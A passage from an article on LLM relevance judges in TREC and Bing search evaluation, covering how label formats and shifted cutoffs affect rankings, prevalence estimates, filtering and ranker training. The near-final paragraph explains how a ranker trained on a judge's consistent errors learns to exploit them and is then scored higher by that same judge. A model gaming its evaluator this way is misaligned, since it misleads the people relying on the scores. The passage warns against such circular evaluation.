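Yes/no labels did best of the three in 2020 and 2021 but worst in 2019. Yes/no and graded labels had nearly equal averages over the three years, at 0.898 and 0.901. Any false positives from the yes/no prompt did little to distort the ranking of systems, at least compared with those from UMBRELA.

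Pairwise judging came last on average, with 0.860, although it agreed most with people about individual passages. When one passage had the highest human grade for its query and the other had a grade of 0, the pairwise judge chose correctly 91% of the time on average, compared with 79% for UMBRELA. Arabzadeh and Clarke suggest that the official ranking may favour yes/no and graded labels because it is based on grades.

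The benchmark used one prompt per format, and the yes/no prompt wasn't a shortened version of UMBRELA's. The results therefore don't show which format keeps system rankings most stable when the prompt changes.

### Which uses tolerate a moved cutoff

Shifted labels matter least when the judge is used to compare systems. A moved cutoff shrinks the gaps between systems' scores but keeps their order, provided the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on every system's results. A very lenient or very strict judge can still hide the differences, because the gaps shrink towards zero as its true and false positive rates approach each other. For example, a judge that accepts everything gives every system the same score. Errors that favour a particular system can change the order, even when the overall false positive rate is low. To check for them, a team can have people label a sample of each system's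 results and compare the judge's error rates across systems.

Shifted labels distort an absolute share of relevant results much more than they distort a ranking of systems. The UMBRELA labels that ranked the 2024 runs with a τ of 0.89 would overstate the number of relevant passages by about 31%. When relevant documents are rare, false positives distort the share more than misses do. The prevalence correction can help if its error rates were measured with the same prompt wording and on similar documents.

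When a judge filters documents and people review the ones it keeps, a false positive takes reviewers little time to discard, but they never see a relevant document that the judge rejected. The main risk is therefore a judge that is too strict. In one test by Faggioli and colleagues on an older TREC collection, GPT-3.5 agreed with the assessors on 90% of the non-relevant documents but only 50% of the relevant ones, so using it as a filter would have removed half of the documents the searcher wanted.

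False positives matter more if the documents go straight to a model that writes an answer. If 10% of the documents were relevant, more than half of those GPT-4 kept with Microsoft's best template would be irrelevant, even though its false positive rate was about 10%.

The 2025 track shows how errors in a filter can carry over into later steps. To score written answers, the organisers had models extract important facts from documents labelled as related or better, then checked which facts each answer contained. These scores were closer to the fully manual ones when NIST's assessors had chosen the documents than when the models had.

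Many methods for training a ranking model on a judge's labels use only which of two documents is better, so adding the same amount to every score does no harm. With yes/no labels, though, a lenient cutoff removes useful training examples. If the judge labels both a passage that answers the query and one that is merely on topic "yes", the ranking model can't learn from those labels to rank the first higher. In Arabzadeh and Clarke's benchmark, GPT-4o gave both passages the same yes/no label in 77% of the comparisons between a passage with the highest human grade for its query and one with a lower grade above 0.

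Consistent errors are worse for training than random ones. Random errors partly cancel out over many examples, but if the judge regularly accepts passages that repeat the query, the ranking model will learn to put such passages first. If the same judge were then used to test the model, it would give the model a higher score for doing so.

Thomas and colleagues warn about this kind of overfitting, although they saw no sign of it at Bing. They report that retraining parts of Bing's ranker on the model's labels produced roughly six months' worth of improvement in a single step, but they don't say which labels they used to measure it. If they used the model's own labels, some of the gain could be circular. Bing also collects labels from real searchers, which would make a fair test.
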